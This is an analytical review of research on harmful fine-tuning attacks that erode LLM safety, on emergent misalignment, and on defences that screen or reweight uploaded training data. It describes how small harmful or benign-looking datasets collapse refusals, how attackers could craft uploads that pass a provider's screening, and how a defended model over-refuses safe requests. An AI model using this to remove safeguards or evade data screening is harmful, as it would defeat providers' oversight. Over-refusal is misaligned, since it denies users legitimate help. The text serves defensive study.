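Testing a model on a different subject from its training data removes some of the doubt about a common source. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on three harmful corpora of 300 examples each. Two contained harmful coding tasks. The third, LLM-LAT, paired general harmful instructions with compliant answers. All three made the model more willing to write harmful code, and LLM-LAT did the most damage on every benchmark.

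| Harmful-code benchmark | Attack success before training (%) | After training on LLM-LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (coding tasks) | 8.1 | 98.5 |
| MalwareBench | 30.7 | 91.6 |
| RMCBench | 25.8 | 97.2 |

The general collection of harmful instructions may include some about hacking, and Tian and colleagues mention excluding only the benchmark requests. Even so, if the model had a separate refusal mechanism for each subject, we would expect the two coding corpora to damage code safety more than the general one.

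These results concern behaviour, and different changes to the weights can produce the same behaviour. Two of the corpora seem to have affected the model differently. After training on LLM-LAT, the model's probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.86 to 0.05 on harmful coding requests. After training on CyberStrike, one of the coding corpora, that probability was still at least 0.6 for 100 of 110 HarmBench requests, but the model went on to produce harmful content in 74 of those 100 cases. The two measurements used different requests, so the contrast may partly reflect the tests, but it is still a reason not to infer a common direction from similar attack success.

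### A harmful direction or a lost refusal

Harmful training would cause damage across domains if it strengthened a general tendency to do harm, but also if it only disabled refusals and exposed abilities the model already had.

Tian and colleagues found considerable evidence for the second explanation. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to separate harmful coding requests from benign ones. In the later layers, the classifiers' scores stayed above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models still contained the information that a request was harmful but complied with at least 97% of the HarmBench requests. The researchers trained new classifiers after fine-tuning, so the way the models encode that information could still have changed. Across five models, the direction that separated harmful from benign requests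 turned by an average of 54 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.58).

After the same training, the models fully refused 59.0% of safe XSTest prompts on average, up from 4.3%, so "loss of refusal" is too simple a description. A direction that only reduced refusals would not have this effect, so harmful fine-tuning must have changed something else as well.

Training can also damage safety without any harmful examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) selects examples from ordinary instruction data in two ways: by taking the 100 whose internal representations are closest to those of harmful examples, and by taking clusters of examples that resemble one another. Training on the clusters did 15.7% more damage to the model's safety, which the paper attributes to overfitting on uniform data. Harmful datasets can be uniform too, especially when every answer begins with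 the same few words, so a test for a harmful direction needs equally repetitive benign data for comparison.

The best evidence for a common harmful mechanism beyond refusal comes from deleting weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each weight W a score based on the loss L of harmful answers:

$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

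Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I(W), by the same approximation as for a training step. Deleting a weight with a strongly negative score would therefore make harmful answers much less probable. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary instructions. Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights was enough to reduce harmful answers sharply.

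They then chose the weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, after removing training prompts that belonged to both. Deleting these weights substantially reduced harmful answers for almost every pair of harms. To check that the model was not just refusing more, they disabled its refusals and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The reduction remained, and the model often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. The weights found for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, but had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

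Refusal alone does not easily explain this result. But safety training seems to have produced the common mechanism, as it did the gradient similarity in GradSafe. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation between harmful and ordinary abilities once the researchers had disabled its refusals. Shared weights are also weaker evidence of a shared direction than shared gradients are, because two kinds of harm can depend on the same weight even if training on one would raise it and training on the other would lower it.

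Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. Deleting weights chosen using one kind of bad advice before fine-tuning usually reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on another kind. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce it. So complying with dangerous requests and generalising from bad advice seem to depend on different weights. If so, no single unsafe direction covers both, although each could have its own.

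Insecure code doesn't contradict any refusals, so it offers a cleaner test of the shared-harm view. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) took models already fine-tuned on insecure code and compared the gradients of individual training examples with those of the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions. The insecure examples had gradients closer to those of the harmful answers than comparison examples of nearly the same form did. The classification score was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is guessing. So gradients connect insecure code with broader harm in at least one model. But harmful training had already changed these models, and the result might not hold in a safety-aware model that keeps training on refusals.

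### The experiment that would decide it

None of these experiments measures losses and gradients for several kinds of harm in the same safety-aware model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides a useful template. It computed gradients in the model's final attention projection layer for 400 examples of insecure code and 400 of insecure code with an educational purpose. Each gradient is a list of more than 26 million numbers. It then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair and subtracted the column averages to remove what the examples had in common.

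The deciding experiment would extend this to more domains and add the losses:

1. Run BDS with BeaverTails alignment data, and save copies of the model at several points in training.
2. Collect examples outside the upload from BeaverTails, AdvBench, RealToxicityPrompts, insecure code and bad medical advice. The last two contain requests that the model would normally answer.
3. Match each harmful example with a benign one of the same format, length and difficulty.
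4. In each saved copy, compute every example's loss, with and without its first five tokens, and its gradient.
5. Compare the gradients between harmful domains, using the matched benign sets as the baseline.

The researcher should measure difficulty as the loss under the base model, before any safety training. Matching harmful and benign examples on the safety-aware model's loss would make their losses equal, erasing the difference the researcher is trying to measure.

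Cosine similarities between single examples can also be low when the gradients share a direction. Suppose every harmful gradient consists of a common part of length 1 and a part of length 5 that is unrelated from one example to the next. Two such gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Averaging 400 gradients from each domain shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.25, so the two domain averages would have a similarity of about 0.94. The experiment should therefore report the similarity between single examples and the similarity between domain averages.

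To separate harm from refusal, one could subtract from each gradient its component along the gradient of a typical refusal. If two harmful gradients are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and the refusal gradient lies along the first axis, their cosine similarity falls from 0.8 to 0. If harmful gradients remained similar after the subtraction, that would favour the shared-harm view, especially if they included gradients from insecure code and bad advice.

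| Harmful loss, compared with matched benign data | Similarity between harmful domains, compared with benign ones | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The loss and direction claims both hold for these domains |
| Higher | No higher | Loss-based weighting can work without a shared direction |
| No higher | Higher | A shared direction exists, but loss-based weighting would miss it |
| No higher | No higher | Neither claim holds |

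The result could differ by domain. AdvBench might belong in the first row and insecure code in the third. A defence that compared gradients could then detect harmful examples that BDS would treat as ordinary data.

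## Which examples does weighting by loss misjudge?

Weighting by loss can work without a shared unsafe direction if harmful examples have higher losses than the benign examples around them. It misjudges benign examples with high loss and harmful examples with low loss, and real uploads probably contain both.

### Hard examples that are harmless

Small-loss selection is an old method for training image classifiers when some of the labels are wrong. Researchers train on the examples with the lowest losses and ignore the rest. A network usually learns patterns that many examples share before it memorises exceptions, so early in training, a photo of a cat labelled "dog" tends to have a high loss because it conflicts with the correctly labelled cats. The method's known fault is that it also discards correctly labelled photos of unusual cats, which have high losses too, and the network may need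 those photos to learn what unusual cats look like.

In small-loss selection, wrong labels stand out because most of the other labels are right. BDS doesn't need most examples to be benign, because its alignment data should keep the loss on harmful answers high. But those data contain nothing about the customer's task, so they can't help distinguish a difficult answer from a bad one.

The softmax rule therefore has the same fault. In the upload below, all four examples start with a weight of 0.25, and the average loss is 1.725. The last column shows the weights after one noiseless update with a multiplier of 1.

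| Example | Loss | Loss minus average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, easy | 0.5 | −1.225 | 0.33 |
| Benign, easy | 0.7 | −1.025 | 0.31 |
| Benign, hard | 2.5 | +0.775 | 0.20 |
| Harmful | 3.2 | +1.475 | 0.17 |

The hard benign example loses weight although nothing is wrong with it. Its loss is 2.0 higher than the easiest example's and only 0.7 lower than the harmful example's, so the rule at first separates it from the easiest example almost three times as fast as from the harmful one.

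The example may regain weight if its loss falls below the average as the model learns the customer's task. But the model learns the example more slowly as its weight falls, so the outcome depends on whether the model learns it before the rule has removed most of its influence.

The best evidence that BDS handles hard benign data comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At p = 0.1, Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 18.3% with BDS and 15.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama2-7B solved 2.7% of the problems before fine-tuning, so the model learned from the uploaded data. If BDS had discarded most of the mathematics as too difficult, we would expect it to score lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

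The difference of 3.1 points is 31 questions out of 1,000, a little under two standard errors if the two results are independent. Joint training, rather than the weights, could also explain the whole gain, because it avoids the separate safety-training stage that Hu and colleagues think makes a model less able to learn. Isolating the effect of the weights would require a comparison with joint training on GSM8K without them. On SST2, where Hu and colleagues made that comparison, the weights lowered accuracy slightly.

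The results were similar on two tasks from the GEM benchmark in which the model turns structured data into sentences, so the method isn't limited to uploads of one-word labels. At p = 0.3, BDS scored 0.88 and 0.70 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference text, while Booster scored 0.84 and 0.63. The harmful scores with BDS were 1.3 and 1.4.

A model could learn the routine problems in an upload well and the rare ones badly, and its average score would barely change if the test consisted mostly of routine problems. A customer who uploaded the data for the rare cases would notice. Plotting each benign example's final weight against its loss under a model without safety training would show how often benign examples with high loss receive low weights.

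### Harmful examples with low loss

A harmful answer can have a low loss if nearly all of its text is ordinary. For example, if a model gives each token of a secure 80-token function a probability of 0.8, the mean loss is 0.22. If an insecure version differs only in four tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, its mean loss is 0.27. Unusual variable names could easily change the loss by more than this. The four tokens may not even be improbable, since models learn to program from public code, much of which is insecure.

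Bad medical advice can be as fluent as good advice. The harmful part may be a single number, and advice that omits a necessary warning may contain no unlikely tokens. Neither kind of example answers a request that the model would normally refuse.

The softmax rule would then *raise* the weight of such data in an upload where the other examples are harder to predict. This is a prediction, since research on emergent misalignment has mostly reported behaviour and activations. Measuring the loss on these datasets under a safety-aware model would settle the matter. Someone who holds the shared-harm view would expect that loss to be higher than the arithmetic above suggests.

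Screening the data by activations might catch some of what loss misses. Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to flag training data likely to change a model's character, both whole datasets and single examples. They measured how far a training answer's activations extend along the vector for a trait, and compared this with the model's own answer to the same request. If the training answer measures 4 along a vector for malice and the model's own answer measures 1, training on it should push the model toward malice. Unlike loss, which responds to any difference between the training answer and what the model would have written, this comparison responds to a difference in one chosen trait.

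Someone has to choose the trait in advance, though, and the vector has to fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* gives reason to doubt the fit, because the direction it found for bad medical advice had almost no similarity to the one for insecure code. An attacker who knows which test a provider uses can also prepare an upload in which each example looks ordinary on that test.

### Harmless data that weaken safety

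Some examples weaken a model's safety without containing anything harmful. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for such examples in two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They removed entries that contained malicious prompts or explicitly harmful information, then scored each remaining example by its similarity to ten known harmful ones.

They measured similarity in two ways. One compares the activations at the last token of the answer. The other uses the gradient g(z) of example z over the first ten tokens of its answer:

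$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

g_harm is the average gradient for dangerous requests paired with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average gradient for the same requests paired with safe answers. A training step on a high-scoring example should make compliance more likely relative to the safe answer.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that the model answered fully, as judged by GPT-3.5. The share was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

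| The 100 training examples | From Alpaca (%) | From Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Most similar to harmful data in activations | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Most similar to harmful data in gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |

Many of the most damaging examples were lists or mathematics. Even 100 mathematics examples chosen at random from Alpaca brought the share to 56.3%, and 100 list examples brought it to 39.4%. He and colleagues suggest that these examples may teach the model to begin its answers with something other than a refusal, which fits the refusal explanation.

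The gradients weakly support this. Their cosine similarity with harmful data was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. All three are small, but only the gradients of the random examples point away from the harmful data on average.

He and colleagues measured similarity, not loss, and their account doesn't require these examples to have high loss. A list of five dinner ideas is probably easy to predict. If so, BDS would not lower the list's weight. The exact rule with the loss gap would do no better, because a model without safety training would predict the list equally well.

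The alignment data might still protect the model, but that protection would come from joint training, not from the weights.

Removing such examples isn't obviously right either, because the customer may want them. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 100 GSM8K examples with the highest gradient scores and, separately, on the 100 with the lowest. With the highest-scoring examples, the model reached 21.0% accuracy in mathematics and answered 53.4% of the harmful instructions. With the lowest-scoring examples, it reached 19.2% and answered 19.4%. A provider could therefore avoid much of the damage and lose little accuracy, though accuracy was already 18.4% before fine-tuning, so the model learned little from either set.

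The damage may also depend on which examples appear together. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports a harmfulness score of 68.7% after fine-tuning on a cluster of mutually similar Dolly examples, compared with 52.3% for the Dolly examples most similar to harmful data. If uniformity is the cause, a training example that is a list might do little damage among 99 varied examples but a lot among 99 other lists. Scoring each example separately can't measure this effect.

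The softmax rule compares examples only by their losses. This could even favor uniform data, because learning one example would lower the loss on the rest and so raise their weights.

### What other methods measure

Several methods replace loss with a different signal. SEAL trains a ranking model to place safe, high-quality examples above unsafe or poor ones. It uses bilevel optimisation, in which an inner problem fine-tunes the language model on the selected data and an outer problem adjusts the selection according to how that model performs on trusted safe data. SAFT uses activations and treats an example as suspect if it is an outlier in a small subspace.

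Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, also use activations but first look for the layer that matters most for refusal. Their method, LARF, has three steps:

1. Strengthen and weaken each layer's weights by 10% or 20%, and count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses each time.
2. Choose the layer where this changes the number of refusals most. It was layer 13 in two Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B.
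3. Score each training example by its cosine similarity, at that layer, to harmful answers minus its similarity to safe answers to the same requests.

LARF needs no gradients and no extra training, and processed Alpaca in about half an hour. To test it, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked as most damaging, so a higher attack success rate means that the method found worse examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench:

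| Method that chose the examples | From Alpaca (%) | From Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.5 | 51.0 |
| SEAL | 13.0 | 65.0 |
| GradSafe | 5.0 | 60.5 |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 12.5 | 50.5 |
| LARF | 39.0 | 85.0 |

On Alpaca, three of the four methods chose examples that did less damage than random ones. LARF was clearly the best here, though GradSafe beat it on two of three benchmarks for Llama-3 with Dolly data.

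Removing the examples LARF flagged helped less than you would expect from these figures. For Llama-3 models trained on code, the attack success rate on the DirectHarm4 benchmark was 22.0% after LARF's filtering and 28.0% after random filtering. For models trained on medical questions, the rates were 28.8% and 29.3%. The original model's rate was 11.3%, so most of the damage from the medical data seems to have come from examples that LARF's filtering left in.

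Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), which *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduces, compares whole datasets. Optimal transport measures the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. SOT gives the uploaded examples weights w that add up to 1, which makes the upload a distribution P(w). It then minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}\big(P(w),Q\big)-\lambda\,\text{OT}\big(P(w),M\big)$$

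where Q is a small trusted sample of the customer's task, M is a set of harmful examples, and λ = 0.5 gives the two terms equal importance. Distances are cosine distances between activations in the model's last layer.

With one example in each reference set, a benign uploaded example that is 0.2 from the safe example and 0.8 from the harmful one adds 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3 to the objective per unit of weight. A harmful uploaded example that is 0.7 from the safe example and 0.1 from the harmful one adds +0.3, so all the weight moves to the benign one. With many reference examples, the weighted uploaded examples together have to match all of Q, which discourages putting all the weight on a few similar ones. SOT then keeps the 80% of examples with the highest weights and trains on them with those weights.

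| Method | Signal | What it needs | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDS | Loss under the model in training | Safe answers to harmful requests | Hard benign data, fluent harmful data |
| SEAL | A learned ranking | Trusted safe data, a ranker trained for the upload | Cut-off set without knowing p |
| SAFT | Position in an activation subspace | Harmful data that stand out as outliers | Harmful data with ordinary activations |
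| LARF | Similarity to harmful and safe answers at one layer | Both kinds of answer to the same requests | Damage spread over many examples |
| SOT | Distance from two reference datasets | Verified examples of the customer's task, harmful data | Kinds of harm missing from the references |

Ranking examples by their similarity to harmful data seems to work poorly unless safe data is also used for comparison. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by gradient similarity to harmful data alone, the lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked. When they included the safe answers, the lowest-ranked examples brought attack success to only 3.8%. Li and colleagues also found that rankings were worse when based on similarity to harmful data alone.

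SOT's ablations fit this too. On an upload from SlimOrca, a collection of general instructions, the harmfulness score was 0.426 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.441 with only the harmful reference, 0.224 with only the safe one and 0.197 with both. Most of SOT's benefit in that test therefore came from recognising examples that resemble the customer's task. To do this, SOT needs about 50 verified examples of that task, which BDS doesn't need.

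The kind of safe data matters. Replacing the task examples with general safe data from BeaverTails raised the harmfulness score under SOT to 0.543, worse than with no defence. The likely reason, as with DSIR's poor results, is that safe answers to dangerous requests resemble harmful uploads in subject.

Similarity in activations is not always reliable either. On GSM8K, He and colleagues found that it ranked examples in the wrong order. Training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data led the model to answer 18.3% of harmful instructions, while training on the 100 least similar led it to answer 47.3%.

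### BDS against its rivals

In their own runs on SST2 uploads, Hu and colleagues compared BDS with SAFT and with a filter that uses a language model to classify each example as harmful or not.

| Method | Harmful score, p = 0.1 (%) | Harmful score, p = 0.3 (%) | Fine-tune accuracy, p = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 35.2 | 40.5 | 90.0 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 29.6 | 91.3 |
| BDS | 1.2 | 1.2 | 93.7 |

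Hu and colleagues explain that a filter either keeps or removes each example, so it leaves some harmful data at full strength and discards some benign data, while BDS only adjusts each example's influence. They add that a filter needs a cut-off, which is hard to set without knowing p, the harmful share of the upload. If 30% of the examples are harmful, a filter that always removes 20% must leave some of them in.

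The difference in the table is too large for this explanation alone. The language-model judge had a harmful score of 35.2 at p = 0.1, slightly worse than the 33.7 from ordinary fine-tuning with no filter. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested missed only 7.71% of harmful examples. A filter that good would cut the harmful ratio from 10% to about 1%, and should produce a much lower harmful score than the judge did.

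The methods also differ in their alignment data. Even without weights, joint training had a far lower harmful score than SAFT at p = 0.3, so a fair comparison of soft weights and filtering would use the same joint training for every method.

A rival team's results are less favourable to BDS. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* tests BDS, SAFT and SEAL alongside SOT, on uploads of 5,000 examples with p = 0.1. The harmful examples came from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. A language model scored the results, and lower scores are safer.

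| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAFT | SEAL | BDS | SOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, SlimOrca | 0.426 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.648 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.1, AGNEWS | 0.291 | 0.361 | 0.288 | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1, MetaMathQA | 0.371 | 0.335 | 0.295 | 0.249 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 0.403 | 0.382 | 0.392 | 0.132 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1, legal questions | 0.259 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.151 | 0.105 |
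| Qwen3, SlimOrca | 0.649 | 0.656 | 0.651 | 0.391 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3, AGNEWS | 0.626 | 0.628 | 0.659 | 0.370 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3, MetaMathQA | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.299 | 0.630 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.654 | 0.562 | 0.231 |

BDS beat both ordinary fine-tuning and SAFT in eight of the nine rows, so loss carries some useful information in these tests too. But the improvement was often modest, and much smaller than in Hu and colleagues' runs. With Llama-3.1 on SlimOrca, BDS left the model considerably more harmful than no defence did, and slightly less helpful (3.62 instead of 3.76 out of 5). On AGNEWS, Llama-3.1's accuracy was 82.1% with BDS and 87.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found a gain there with Llama2-7B.

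The difficulty of the benign data can't fully explain the failure on SlimOrca. Varied benign answers would likely cause such a failure if their losses were as high as those of the harmful ones, but BDS worked fairly well on the same task with Qwen3 and worst on MetaMathQA.

The set-up may matter more. SOT's models trained for two passes over the data, compared with 20 in most of Hu and colleagues' runs. If BDS also had two passes, each example's weight received only two direct updates, which left little time for the weights of harmful and benign examples to separate. The trusted data matter as well. If BDS had received examples of the customer's task instead of refusals, nothing in the run would have kept the loss on harmful answers high. SOT's researchers also had an interest in their own method performing better, as Hu and colleagues did.

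In SOT's ablation on SlimOrca with Llama-3.1, removing suspect examples worked much better than reducing their influence with soft weights. The harmfulness score was 0.377 with SOT's weights alone and 0.205 when the researchers used those weights only to discard the bottom 20% of examples. But the cut-off suited the upload, since it removed twice as many examples as were harmful, so the result doesn't answer Hu and colleagues' objection about an unknown p.

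### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained with a defence can also misjudge the requests it later receives. In Hu and colleagues' own XSTest run, the BDS-trained model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 2.4%. It refused 89.0% of the unsafe prompts and answered 11.0%. Some of those answers were harmless. For example, when asked why immigrants should not sit on the same plane as white people, the model replied that they should be allowed to.

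Hu and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to the base model's limited understanding of language. That is plausible for Llama2-7B, but they give no XSTest results for the model without BDS or for joint training without weights. The alignment data are at least as likely a cause, because they contain only harmful requests with safe answers, so the model can't learn from them that a request can sound dangerous but be harmless.

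The weights could make this harder to correct, since they would reduce the influence of any helpful answers to such requests in a customer's uploaded data. Adding some of these answers to the alignment dataset might solve the problem, since BDS trains on that dataset at full weight.
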